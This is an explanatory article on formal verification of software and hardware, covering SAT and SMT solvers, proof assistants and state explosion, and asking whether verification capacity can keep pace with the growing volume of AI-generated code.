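# Can Formal Verification Keep Pace with AI-Generated Code and Hardware?

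## What formal verification is and what limits it

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program or circuit meets a stated requirement in every case covered by its mathematical model. Chip designers use it to check circuits before manufacture, and programmers have applied it to operating-system kernels, compilers and cloud services. Engineers still check most software by testing, which means running a program on chosen inputs and looking at the results. One reason proof is rare, according to *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), is that it takes far more human work than writing the program. AI systems now produce growing quantities of code and chip designs, and whether proof can keep up depends on which parts of verification require the most human work and computation.

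### A bug that tests can miss

Binary search looks for a value in a sorted array. It compares the value with the middle element, discards the half that cannot contain it, and repeats. To find the middle, most programs average two positions:

```
int midpoint(int low, int high) {
    return (low + high) / 2;
}
```

The function is mathematically correct, but a Java `int` has 32 bits and can't exceed 2,147,483,647. When the sum goes past that, it wraps around to a negative number, and half of that is not a valid array position. The software engineer Joshua Bloch had written this line into Java's standard library, where it remained for about nine years before it broke someone's program. Bloch (2006) recounts in *Extra, Extra* that the same mistake had remained for two decades in a textbook by Jon Bentley, who had both proved the program correct and tested it.

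Tests missed the bug because the sum overflows only in arrays of about a billion elements, which hardly anyone could build in the 1980s. Testing the midpoint function alone with random non-negative integers would have triggered the bug on about half the tries, so what a test finds depends on where the tester thinks to look. Testing every input is impractical, because about 2.3 × 10^18 pairs satisfy 0 ≤ low ≤ high, and checking them at a billion pairs a second would take about 73 years. Fuzzing, or testing a program with many automatically generated inputs, enlarges the sample. But the sample is still finite, as Delmas, Hassan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Kani*, a paper on a verification tool for the Rust language, and passing those tests guarantees nothing about other inputs.

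A proof can cover all the pairs at once, but first someone has to define "correct" in a specification, a precise statement of what a program or circuit must or must not do. For a single function, the specification usually consists of a precondition, which the caller must meet, and a postcondition, which the result must then meet. Here the precondition is 0 ≤ low ≤ high, and the postcondition is that the result equals the true average, rounded down. A single requirement, such as "no addition overflows", is called a property, and an input or run that violates it is called a counterexample.

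The documentation of SBV, a Haskell library that passes such questions to an automatic solver, uses this function as an example. For the faulty version, the solver returns a counterexample in which `low` and `high` both equal 2,147,483,647 and the computed midpoint is −1. For the repaired version, `low + (high - low) / 2`, it finds no overflow and confirms the value for every pair that meets the precondition. Without the precondition, the repaired version would fail too, since a large negative `low` can make the subtraction overflow.

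Bentley's description of the line as the average of two numbers, truncated to an integer, is true of mathematical integers but not of 32-bit integers, whose sum can overflow. Bloch made a similar mistake. The fix his article first proposed for C and C++ relied on signed overflow, whose result the C standard leaves undefined, and a reader corrected it in 2008. A proof is about a model of the program, so it applies to the running program only as far as the model matches it. This is why Bloch wants programmers to test even code they have proved correct.

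### Three ways to get a guarantee

Engineers have three main ways to get this kind of guarantee, which differ mostly in how much of the argument a person has to supply.

With fully automatic solving, a person supplies the program and the property. A tool translates the program into a logical formula, adds the condition that the property fails somewhere, and passes the result to a solver. A SAT solver determines whether any choice of values makes a formula of true/false variables true; an SMT solver also handles numbers, bit-vectors, arrays and similar theories. If the solver finds such values, they describe a concrete failing run, called a counterexample. If no such values exist, the property holds in every run that the formula describes. In Kani, a tool of this kind by Delmas and colleagues, the programmer writes something that resembles an ordinary unit test, except that its inputs stand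 for all values of their type at once. Loops are a problem because the tool copies out the loop body a fixed number of times, and the formula doesn't cover longer runs. Many automatic methods are called model checking, which *Model Checking and the State Explosion Problem* (Clarke, Klieber and colleagues, 2012) describes as applying to systems that have finitely many states or that engineers can abstract to finitely many.

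Program verifiers such as Dafny and Verus require more work from the programmer, who writes the specification and intermediate facts into the code. The verifier turns this annotated code into logical queries for an SMT solver. The hardest annotation to supply is usually the loop invariant, a statement that is true before and after every pass through a loop. For binary search, the invariant could be that if the value is in the array, it lies between positions `low` and `high`. This is true at the start, when the range is the whole array. Each pass preserves it because the array is sorted and the program discards only the half that cannot hold the value. Once the range is empty, the value cannot be in the array. This argument covers any number of passes, whereas unrolling the loop covers only a fixed number. However, a failed proof attempt is ambiguous. *The AutoProof Verifier* (2015), a paper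 on a verifier for the Eiffel language, explains that either the code and the specification are inconsistent, or the program is correct but the solver needs more annotations to prove it.

In a proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, a person writes a proof and the system checks it step by step. Users seldom write the smallest steps themselves. Instead, they call tactics, which are small programs that build pieces of the proof. Alastair Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London who spent twelve years on formal methods before turning mainly to fuzzing, says the attraction is that the proof can be as intricate as the program requires. How far a project gets depends on how intricate the proof is and how much time users have to find and write it.

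### Finding a proof and checking one

Checking an argument is much easier than finding one. Suppose a formula has 300 true/false variables. A single pass through the formula shows whether a given assignment of values makes it true. Finding such an assignment may mean searching among 2^300 combinations, and no known method always avoids a search of that order. Donaldson observes that loop invariants and written proofs are likewise hard for people to produce but easy for machines to check.

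This imbalance also determines what an engineer has to trust. A proof checker is the small program that accepts or rejects a finished proof; in a proof assistant it is called the kernel. Lean's reference manual describes a minimal kernel that only checks proofs, so that a bug in a proof-building tactic cannot make the system accept a false theorem. Rocq's manual uses the name "de Bruijn criterion" for the principle that trusted code should be small and well separated, however complex the rest of the system becomes. A proof that the kernel accepts is therefore equally trustworthy whether it came from an expert, a search program or a language model. However, the kernel checks the proof only against the theorem as stated, so it cannot detect a mistake in the specification.

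Checking a proof is also fast only relative to the proof's length, and some proofs are enormous. A counterexample is short, but showing that none exists takes an argument that covers every case. The arguments that SAT solvers produce generally amount to proofs by resolution, a rule that combines two "either/or" statements into a third. Buss (2018), in *(Un)Reasonable (In)Effectiveness*, recalls Armin Haken's 1985 result that resolution needs exponentially long proofs for formulas that express the pigeonhole principle, the fact that n + 1 pigeons do not fit one each into n holes. Even where short resolution proofs exist, no efficient algorithm can always find them unless P = NP. *An Exponential Separation between Deterministic CDCL and DPLL Solvers* (2026) contrasts this result with more optimistic theorems about solvers with ideal heuristics. P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions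 are quick to check is also quick to solve, and most researchers believe it to be false.

### Limits from theory

SAT, the problem that SAT solvers address, is NP-complete. This means that its solutions are quick to check and that every other problem with quickly checkable solutions can be translated into it, so a fast method for SAT would work for all of them. Each added variable doubles the number of possible assignments, and every known algorithm takes exponential time on the worst formulas.

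The state of a system is the content of all its memory at one moment. Each added bit doubles the number of possible states, which researchers call the state explosion problem. Tripakis (2019) gives examples in *Formal System Modeling*, a lecture at Northeastern University. A circuit with ten one-bit memory elements has 1,024 states, which a modern model checker can handle easily. Ten 32-bit integers have 2^320 states, or about 2 × 10^96, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. States also multiply across parallel processes. Ten processes with ten states each have ten billion combinations. Doubling the states per process raises that to about ten trillion, while doubling the number of processes raises it to 10^20. The difficulty of checking a system therefore grows faster with the number of components than with the complexity of each one.

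Verification tools do not have to check these states one by one. The solver that handled the midpoint function did not go through 10^18 pairs. Donaldson groups the remedies by how they work. Abstraction merges many states into one by discarding detail, at the risk of false alarms. Pruning skips states provably equivalent to others, and symbolic methods describe large sets of states with one formula. How much these methods reduce the work depends on the system. In a protocol where every node connects to every other, exploiting symmetry can reduce the work by a factorial factor. In a ring the reduction is only by a linear factor, and without symmetry there is none.

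Programs with unbounded memory face a different obstacle. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Such problems are called undecidable, and most questions about bugs are undecidable too. For example, if a program ends with a false assertion, a tool that could always determine whether the assertion fails could also determine whether the program reaches its end. Undecidability rules out only a tool that is always right and always gives an answer. A tool that is always right when it answers but sometimes returns "unknown" is possible, and is useful if "unknown" is rare enough. Physical computers have finite memory, so their programs escape undecidability in principle, but a space of 2^320 states is far too large to check one state at a time.

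NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so it doesn't settle how a solver will fare on the formulas engineers actually have. *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* (Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh, 2026) notes that SAT solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables from hardware and software verification. These formulas have structure because they come from circuits and programs that people designed, but it is still unclear which structure makes a formula easy. *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the gap between theory and practice as a puzzle more than three decades old. Intuition has misled researchers, who conjectured that formulas stating that x times y equals y times x, for multiplication circuits, lacked short resolution proofs, and then found some. Singh and colleagues also prove that no procedure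 can decide in general whether a family of formulas has short proofs, so a complete theory of easy instances may never exist. To forecast how long the next formula will take, an engineer has to measure similar ones, and the forecast can still be badly wrong.

### Four problems of scale

Computational demands are only part of what has held formal verification back. Donaldson attributes its modest practical impact almost entirely to four problems of scale: those of proofs, algorithms, tools and teams. The account is personal and mostly about software, and it describes each problem as it stood before the recent advances in AI.

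Written proofs can be much longer than the code they verify. The seL4 operating-system kernel has 8,700 lines of C, and the proofs that the code meets its specification run to about 165,000 lines of Isabelle, or about 19 lines of proof for each line of code. CompCert, a verified C compiler, has a lower ratio, with about 32,000 lines of proof for 6,000 lines of compiler. A study of seL4 and other large Isabelle developments suggests that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement, so a specification twice as long would need about four times the proof. A minor lemma may also turn out to need extra machinery, which the user then has to add to every theorem that depends on the lemma, and nobody can tell in advance how much work remains. The proofs must also be updated when the code changes. When the seL4 team added one feature to the kernel, this took about a person-year.

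The algorithmic problem is the practical effect of undecidability and state explosion, and engineers often experience it as unpredictable verification. Donaldson's tool GPUVerify looked for data races in programs for graphics processors. A data race occurs when two threads access the same memory in no fixed order and at least one of them writes to it. Such programs run thousands of threads, but a race involves exactly two, so the tool examined one arbitrary pair and treated the effects of the others abstractly. It handled most programs in real benchmark collections, and when it failed, program size was seldom the reason. Switching from one SMT solver to another could change the results dramatically, and simplifying a program sometimes made verification much slower for no apparent reason. Donaldson expects language models to help less with this problem than with the other three, because a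 clever model does not shrink a system's state space.

Tools have to cope with languages as people use them. Researchers often define a method for a small model language, but production code contains preprocessor macros, templates, inline assembly and elaborate build systems. The team behind Coverity, a commercial program analyser, had to parse the many dialects of C that its customers' compilers accepted before it could analyse any code. Shared infrastructure now handles much of the parsing, but tool builders still have to decide what each odd feature means for a proof. Donaldson adds that universities give researchers little credit for such work.

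Finally, teams need people who have mastered the method, and proof assistants are notoriously slow to learn. Teams also need to divide the work. Programmers commonly deliver software in small, independent increments, but a small change in code can force a large change in a proof or disrupt the conditions an automatic tool was tuned for. Members of the seL4 project reported that the interfaces between parts of a proof are rarely small or stable. They were able to divide the proofs among team members only because the project's specialists had designed the proof structure to allow it.

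## How fast AI-generated code is growing, and what keeping pace means

Published estimates of AI's share of new code range from about a quarter to three quarters, depending on whose code the researchers count and how they count it. Most cover software, although AI systems also write RTL, the code that describes the design of digital chips. Whether verification can keep up also depends on how fast the total amount of code is growing and how much of it people will rely on.

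### Estimates of AI's share

The highest figure comes from Google, a leading AI developer, describing its own work. According to Blake (2026), in *AI Coding Writes 75% of Google Code but Fails Security*, the company reported in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new production code, which engineers then approved. The share was 50% in autumn 2025.

Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) gives a longer series of estimates. Sonar, which sells code-verification software, ran the survey online in October 2025. All 1,149 respondents had used AI at work in the past year, so the results leave out developers who don't use it. On average, the 979 who gave figures estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" 42% of the code they committed (recorded in a project's history). From memory, they put the share at 6% for 2023 and 19% for 2024, and they predicted 55% for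 2026 and 65% for 2027. "Assisted" can include code that a person mostly wrote.

Researchers who examine the code itself tend to get lower numbers. *Who is using AI to code?* (*Science*, 2026) used a classifier trained to recognise AI-generated Python functions on more than 30 million commits by 160,097 developers on GitHub, the code-hosting site, and estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States. The blogger flamehaven, in *AI-Assisted Coding*, compares two other estimates. The analytics company DX surveyed developers at more than 400 companies and got 51.9% for the second quarter of 2026, which it interprets as the share of coding work they delegate to AI. GitClear, which analyses changes in code repositories, estimates that closer to a quarter of commits are AI-assisted.

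*Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* (Cawley, 2026), published by TechRadar in November, reports on a study that concluded that verification "has not kept pace with that shift". We can learn less from this study because a count of teams that ship some AI-generated code doesn't measure how much they ship, so it can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

AI's share of code doesn't by itself show how fast the total amount of code is growing. Suppose people keep writing the same amount by hand while AI's share rises from 42% to 65% in two years, as Sonar's respondents expected. The human share would fall from 58% to 35%, so the total would grow by a factor of 0.58/0.35, or about 1.7, which means doubling roughly every 33 months. If people write less by hand as AI writes more, the same shares imply slower growth.

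In a survey by LocalStack, which sells cloud-testing tools, 65% of respondents said their teams produced at least twice as much code as before they adopted AI, and 32% said at least five times as much (Pogorelec, 2026, *AI coding boom exposes cracks in cloud development*). Respondents also estimated that nearly 40% of AI-generated code never reaches production.

Programmers usually submit a code change as a pull request, which colleagues can inspect before merging it into the project. AAIF, a Linux Foundation organisation concerned with AI agents, reports that the software company Datadog handles nearly 10,000 pull requests a week. At A Place for Mom, one team using AI agents opened 3,478 pull requests in ten months and merged 2,822 of them.

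### Lines written and software released

The largest study of what happens to this code is *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, by Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026). They combined public GitHub records with Microsoft's data on AI tool use, covering more than 100,000 developers. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, and compared how the two groups' activity changed. The table gives their estimates for developers who had adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer and agents that work alone.

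| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Whether output has grown seventeenfold or by less than a third therefore depends on what one counts. Lines of code measure the volume of text, not how much the software does, how hard it is to verify or whether anyone runs it. A line count includes boilerplate and duplicated code, and a careful rewrite that shortens a program counts as negative output. Releases are closer to what users receive, but the study didn't measure how much code each contained. Demirer and colleagues found more new applications in four app marketplaces, but no increase in total use of new applications during their first three months. Their data exclude software that companies keep for internal use, and they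 could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human work at later stages, such as reviewing pull requests. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace the other, with zero meaning not at all. For example, suppose a stage gives equal weight to incoming code X and human effort H, both initially 1. With an elasticity of 0.25, the standard formula for its output is (½X^−3 + ½H^−3)^(−1/3). If X grows without limit and H stays at 1, output approaches 2^(1/3), or about 1.26, so unlimited code would raise the stage's output by only 26%. Real gains can be larger because agents also do some of the work at later stages.

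### Vulnerabilities in AI-written code

The growth of AI-generated code matters more for verification if the code often has serious faults. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) asked seven language models to each write code for 500 security-critical tasks, for a total of 3,500 pieces of code. COBALT, an analysis tool made by the company they founded, reported at least one vulnerability in 55.8% of them.

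COBALT first searches for suspicious patterns, such as a call to `malloc(n * sizeof(int))` in a C program that never checks the size of `n`. It can then express the failure condition as a formula and pass it to the SMT solver Z3, which can return n = 2^30 + 1. An integer takes four bytes, and in 32-bit arithmetic four times this `n` wraps around to 4. The program would reserve four bytes for about a billion integers and then write far past the end of that memory.

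The 55.8% includes code in which COBALT only recognised a pattern and Z3 confirmed nothing. Z3 confirmed 1,055 findings, so at most 30% of the 3,500 pieces contain a confirmed one. Even the confirmed findings depend on how the program is modelled. The query lets `n` take any 32-bit value, but an attacker may not be able to supply such a value to a complete program. Most 64-bit systems would also do the multiplication in 64 bits, where this `n` causes no overflow. Blain and Noiseux built attacks for seven selected findings, and six worked: four memory faults, a cracked password hash and a database query that exposed every record.

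The average also depends heavily on the mix of tasks. COBALT flagged 87% of the answers to integer-arithmetic tasks but only 25% of the answers to cryptography tasks, and each of the five categories had 100 tasks. Rates for individual models ranged from 48.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4% for GPT-4o, and none of the seven models tested is among the leading models at the end of 2026. The study has no human-written code for comparison.

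*How secure is AI-generated Code* (2024) also found a high rate of vulnerabilities. It used the bounded model checker ESBMC to check 26.6 million lines of AI-written C and found vulnerabilities in 62% of the files. *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%* (Constantin, 2026) reports newer results from the security company Veracode, which tracked more than 100 models for a year. Veracode's 56% is the share of code that passed, so about 44% failed. The similarity between that 56% and COBALT's 55.8% is a coincidence.

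Tools can evidently search AI-written code for certain faults in bulk. In a smaller experiment, Blain and Noiseux showed models 89 pieces of their own code that contained confirmed vulnerabilities, and the models recognised the problem in 70. The experiment included no sound code, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. Searching for known kinds of fault is much less demanding than formal verification, so code that COBALT marks as clean may still do the wrong thing.

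### The share that can be verified

Keeping pace means that verification capacity grows at least as fast as the output that needs verifying. Suppose output doubles every *a* months and capacity doubles every *b* months. After *t* months, output is 2^(t/a) times its original level and capacity is 2^(t/b) times its own. Dividing the second by the first gives the change in the share that can be verified:

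```
share after t months = original share × 2^(t(1/b − 1/a))
```

The formula applies as long as the result stays below 100%. The share rises if *b* is smaller than *a*, stays the same if the two are equal, and falls towards zero if *b* is larger.

In a hypothetical case where output doubles every 12 months and verification capacity doubles every 24, output grows 16-fold over 48 months and capacity grows fourfold, so the share of output that can be verified falls to a quarter of its original level. A company that could verify 20 of its 100 programs at the start could verify 80 of 1,600 at the end. Its verified share would have fallen from 20% to 5%, and the number of unverified programs would have risen from 80 to 1,520.

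In this example, the share halves every 24 months. A one-off tenfold increase in capacity would offset about 80 months of decline, after which the share would fall below its starting point. The share stops declining only if capacity keeps growing as fast as output.

No published figure supplies a reliable value for *a*. Adopting a coding tool produces a jump in output, but growth continues at that rate only if the tools keep improving or more people adopt them. Twice as many separate programs of the same kind need about twice the verification work, but a program that doubles in size may need more than that, as the proofs in large Isabelle projects suggest. If the work grew with the square of program size, and programs doubled in size every 12 months, the work would double every six months. *a* should therefore be the doubling time of the verification work, which may be shorter than that of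 the code.

### Three queues

Verification capacity is also more than one quantity, because work can pile up waiting for processors, for a result or for a person. Faster computers do little to shorten the wait for a person.

The 2024 ESBMC study covered about 310,000 programs, with a limit of 500 seconds each. If every program had used the full 500 seconds, one processor would have needed almost five years to check them all. But each program could be checked separately, so about 1,800 processors could have finished in a day. Capacity for this kind of work therefore depends largely on how much money is available for processors.

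Elapsed time is how long a programmer waits for an answer. Extra machines shorten it only if the work can be divided, and a single hard proof may not divide well. Testing already involves such delays. Pogorelec reports that 42% of respondents to the LocalStack survey waited more than ten minutes for each code update to reach the shared environment where they test it. Datadog's 10,000 pull requests a week amount to about one a minute, day and night. If each needed an hour-long proof, about 60 proofs would be running at any moment, which is affordable. But every change would still wait an hour, and other changes merged in the meantime could affect the result.

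Human attention is the hardest of the three to expand. If each of those 10,000 pull requests took a person 15 minutes to review, the reviews would take 2,500 hours a week, the full working time of more than 60 people. Writing proofs has taken far more human time. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, notes that verifying the seL4 kernel took 20 person-years, or about half a day per line of code. Kleppmann expects language models to take over most of the proof writing, leaving people mainly with the specifications.

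Surveys of ordinary software development suggest that engineers are already short of time to check code. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, paid for the survey. Of the respondents, 45% said review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in software delivery, and 67% said pull requests had grown larger. Reviews had become slower since adopting AI for 38% and faster for 25%. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a survey of 300 engineering leaders by Undo, a debugging company. The leaders estimated that their engineers spent 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 producing code, and 79% said releases came no faster than before AI. Both sponsors sell remedies for the problem they asked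 about, but the answers fit the pattern that Demirer and colleagues found in GitHub's records.

A shortage of attention does not always delay code, because people can skip checking it. Only 48% of Sonar's respondents fully agreed that they always check AI-assisted code before committing it, although 96% did not fully trust it to work correctly. Undo's respondents estimated that 35% of AI-generated code reached production before their teams fully understood it.

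### How much code needs proof

Not all code needs the same guarantee. Christian Kästner, a software engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in LeadDev's *You can't verify all the AI-generated code* (2026) that much of the extra output is disposable: internal dashboards, one-off scripts and small tools that nobody would have bothered to write before. Proving a script correct is seldom worthwhile if someone will run it once and look at the result. Kleppmann explains that most software has gone unproved because bugs usually cost less than the proofs that would prevent them. But users often bear the cost of bugs, so developers may verify less than would be best for everyone. Cheaper proofs would make verification worthwhile for more programs.

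The share that matters is therefore the code whose failure would do enough harm to justify a proof. AI is already writing some of it. In Sonar's survey, 58% of respondents said their teams used AI on business-critical or mission-critical services. The need for proof can also vary within a program. An engineer might prove that a payment system never creates money, prove only that its image-handling code has no memory errors, and test the rest.

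Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, told Kerner that changes to payment logic, authorisation rules, database structure and shared interfaces should go to an engineer who owns that area. Most of CodeRabbit's own low-risk changes ship without human review. Sorting changes this way saves attention only if a person or tool can tell which ones are risky, and 68% of respondents to the LeadDev survey said reviewers do not consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny.

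## How SAT solvers work and how much faster they have become

Many automatic verification tools use a SAT solver for their hardest work, giving it a formula whose solutions represent failing runs. The formula is a list of clauses. Each clause joins literals, which are variables or their negations, with "or", and a solution must make every clause true. Circuits translate easily into this form. For example, three clauses describe a gate whose output z is true exactly when its inputs x and y are both true: "not z or x", "not z or y" and "z or not x or not y".

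Nearly all modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). The solver guesses values until some clause becomes false, works out which guesses caused the failure, and adds a clause that rules out that combination for the rest of the search.

### Clause learning on a small formula

This formula has five variables and six clauses:

```
1.  not a  or  not c  or  d
2.  not d  or  e
3.  not a  or  not d  or  not e
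4.  not a  or  c  or  d
5.  a  or  b
6.  a  or  not b  or  c
```

The solver starts with a decision, a guess at one variable's value. Suppose it sets a to true. In the next step, unit propagation, it looks for clauses that only one remaining literal can make true, because that literal must hold in any solution that agrees with the guesses so far. It finds none here, so it sets b to true, which also forces nothing, and then sets c to true. Now clause 1 forces d to be true, and clause 2 forces e to be true. All three literals of clause 3 are then false, which is a conflict.

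The solver works backwards to find the cause. Clause 3 failed because a, d and e were all true, and e was true only because clause 2 forced it. Resolution, the rule that combines two clauses into a third, cancels e from clauses 2 and 3 and leaves "not a or not d". The solver adds this as clause 7. It follows from the original clauses, so adding it can't remove a solution. The new clause doesn't include b, which had nothing to do with the conflict.

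If a is true, clause 7 forces d to be false. The solver therefore jumps back to the point just after its first decision, erasing the values of b and c, and sets d to false. Clause 1 then forces c to be false, which makes clause 4 false. Resolving clause 4 with clause 1 removes c, and resolving the result with clause 7 removes d. This leaves the clause "not a", so a is false in every solution.

The solver now jumps back to the start and sets a to false. Clause 5 forces b to be true, and clause 6 forces c to be true. Only clause 2 is still open, and setting d to false satisfies it, so the search ends with a solution after two conflicts. If the formula had also contained the clause "a or not c", the solver would have reached a conflict with no decisions left to undo, which would have proved that the formula has no solution.

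DPLL, the older method from which CDCL grew, backtracks without learning clauses. On this formula it would change c, fail again, change b and then repeat both failures, making four conflicts in total. If twenty irrelevant variables replaced b, DPLL could repeat the two failures for each of their 2^20 combinations, which is about two million conflicts, while CDCL would still need only two.

Much of a solver's speed comes from how it carries out these steps, as Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) describe in *The SAT Museum*, a study of three decades of solvers. Propagation takes most of the running time. In 2001 the solver Chaff reduced this work by watching only two literals in each clause and examining the clause only when one of them became false. It also introduced a quick way of choosing which variable to guess next, favouring those involved in recent conflicts. Because learned clauses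 accumulate and slow propagation, solvers regularly delete those that seem least useful. They also restart often, dropping their current guesses but keeping the learned clauses. Since 2007 most have remembered each variable's last value, so a restart loses little progress.

### Simplifying the formula

Solvers can also shrink the formula before they search. In the example, e appears only in clauses 2 and 3. A preprocessor can remove e by replacing both clauses with their resolvent, "not a or not d", because any solution to the smaller formula allows a value of e that satisfies the original clauses. The search then starts with the clause that CDCL learned from its first conflict. Eliminating a variable can greatly increase the number of clauses, so preprocessors usually do it only when the formula stays small.

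In 2005 a solver that combined the preprocessor SatElite with the existing solver MiniSat won the annual SAT Competition by a wide margin. PrecoSAT, the 2009 winner, was the first to simplify the formula repeatedly during the search, which is harder to schedule because it takes time away from searching.

Symmetry breaking keeps a solver from searching equivalent cases separately. For example, the pigeonhole formula states that n + 1 pigeons fit one each into n holes. The holes are interchangeable, so if the solver fails with the first pigeon in hole 1, it would also fail with that pigeon in hole 2. It can therefore assume that the first pigeon is in hole 1. This leaves the same problem with one fewer pigeon and one fewer hole, and after n such steps no hole remains for the last pigeon. A symmetry-breaking tool searches a formula for interchangeable parts and adds clauses that rule out some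 equivalent assignments while keeping at least one from each group.

### Old solvers on new computers

Faster computers account for some of the progress in SAT solving. To separate their effect from that of better algorithms, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*. One team consisted of three solvers from 1996 to 2003 on a computer from 2019. The other had three solvers from 2016 and 2019 on a 1999 computer with a 467 MHz Pentium III processor and 1.5 gigabytes of memory. Each solver had 900 seconds for each of 200 formulas. The researchers also ran the other combinations, which gives the following numbers of solved formulas:

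| Computer | Grasp (1996) | zChaff (2001) | siege (2003) | Glucose (2016) | CaDiCaL (2019) | MapleSAT (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 73 | 48 | 37 | 106 | 98 | 77 |
| 2019 | 76 | 71 | 93 | 188 | 190 | 195 |

The old solvers solved an average of 53 formulas on the old computer and 80 on the new one, while the new solvers averaged 94 on the old computer. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms contributed at least as much as hardware. The table also shows that the two gains depend on each other. The new computer alone added 27 formulas and the new solvers alone added 41, but together they added 138, about twice the sum of the separate gains. Grasp hardly benefited from two decades of hardware improvements.

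The choice of formulas may favour the newer solvers. The formulas came from competitions in 2009 and 2012, and developers had widely used this collection to tune their programs. The researchers also had to avoid recent formulas that were too large for the old computer, and they warn that the result may not hold for other collections.

### Three decades of winners on the same hardware

Some prominent researchers doubt that solvers have improved much since the early 2000s. According to Biere and colleagues, Karem Sakallah and Joao Marques-Silva claimed that the field had seen no "major performance breakthrough" in close to two decades. Sakallah and Marques-Silva created Grasp, the solver that introduced clause learning in its modern form, so their claim deserves some weight.

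Biere and colleagues tested two dozen SAT solvers, including most competition winners since 2002, the winner of a first contest in 1992, and Grasp. Some of the code survived only on its developers' old computers, and much of it needed repairs before a modern compiler would accept it. They ran every solver on the same type of 2016 processor, with a limit of 5,000 seconds per formula, on six sets of competition formulas from 2002 to 2022. Newer solvers generally solved more formulas in all six sets. Progress was slow in most years, with a jump every three to five years. One jump followed the arrival of preprocessing around 2005, and a less uniform one came between 2016 and 2020.

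A later talk by Biere gives the counts for the 2022 set of 400 formulas:

| Solver | Year | Formulas solved |
|---|---|---|
| abcdSAT | 2015 | 222 |
| MapleSAT, three versions | 2016–2018 | 237 each |
| MapleSAT | 2019 | 245 |
| Kissat | 2020 | 276 |
| Kissat-MAB | 2021 | 284 |
| Kissat-MAB-HyWalk | 2022 | 281 |
| SBVA-CaDiCaL | 2023 | 272 |

The four researchers behind the museum study have all entered or organised the competition. They acknowledge their interest in showing that it produces progress, and that developers tune new solvers on earlier competitions' formulas. But tuning can't easily explain why recent solvers also do better on formulas from 2002, and the solvers up to 2021 could not have been tuned on the 2022 set. The data show that solvers have kept improving. Whether any improvement was a "breakthrough" is partly a matter of taste, since nothing in the table compares with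 the arrival of clause learning.

The evidence is weaker for incremental solving, in which a tool sends the solver a series of related formulas and the solver keeps what it has learned from one to the next. Many verification tools work this way. Biere and colleagues cite a study of optimisation problems in which competition winners from 2016 to 2020 did no better than the much older MiniSat, except on two families of formulas. But in a more recent study of another incremental task, CaDiCaL beat MiniSat by a large margin.

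### The 2026 competition and the yearly rate

The solver satsuma-iter+kissat, which combines Kissat with the symmetry-breaking tool Satsuma, won the main track of the 2026 SAT Competition. It solved 276 formulas with a limit of 5,000 seconds each, according to *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a news post by SAtRes, a solver research group in Karlsruhe. The rules in the SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* provided for 300 to 600 formulas, so the winner solved between 46% and 92% of them. The main track is for solvers that run on one processor core, and parallel solvers compete separately.

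In 2025 the winner solved 327 of 400 formulas, according to *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025). The lower number in 2026 does not mean that solvers got worse, because both the formulas and the computers changed. The qualifying formulas also get harder as solvers improve, because each team must submit 20 new ones, including at least ten that take MiniSat more than a minute but that the team's own solver can solve within an hour.

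Calculating a yearly rate therefore requires solvers that ran on the same formulas. In Biere's table, the rise from 222 in 2015 to 281 in 2022 amounts to 3.4% a year. The rate depends heavily on the years chosen. It was 1.1% a year from 2016 to 2019, but 13% in 2020 alone. In the Time Leap Challenge, the two groups of solvers are about 18 years apart on average. Their counts imply growth of about 3% a year on the old computer and 5% on the new one, although the same solvers ran on both.

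None of these figures measures how fast verification capacity is growing. At 3.4% a year, a count doubles in about 21 years, but a count of 281 can't double in a set of 400 formulas. The count also doesn't measure speed. If a solver became ten times faster on every formula it could already solve but solved no new ones, its count would stay the same, yet a company using it could check ten times as many programs of that kind. Conversely, solving one more formula may be a huge advance on a problem that nobody else needs to solve.

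### Why some formulas stay hard

For some formulas, no improvement to clause learning alone would be enough. The pigeonhole formula for n holes and n + 1 pigeons has one variable for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole. One clause per pigeon requires it to be in some hole, and one clause for each hole and pair of pigeons prevents the two from sharing that hole. With ten holes, the formula has 110 variables and 561 clauses, which is tiny compared with the formulas engineers solve every day.

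Haken proved in 1985 that any resolution proof that the pigeons don't fit in n holes needs at least c^n steps, for some constant c greater than 1 and all sufficiently large n. Doubling the number of holes squares this bound, so a bound of a thousand steps would become a million. CDCL derives every clause it learns by resolution, so the bound applies to its running time however well it chooses its decisions. A faster computer only shortens each step. People find the problem easy because they count the pigeons and the holes, but a clause can't express "at most ten of these are true" compactly. Symmetry breaking avoids the bound because assuming that the first pigeon sits in hole 1 is not a resolution step.

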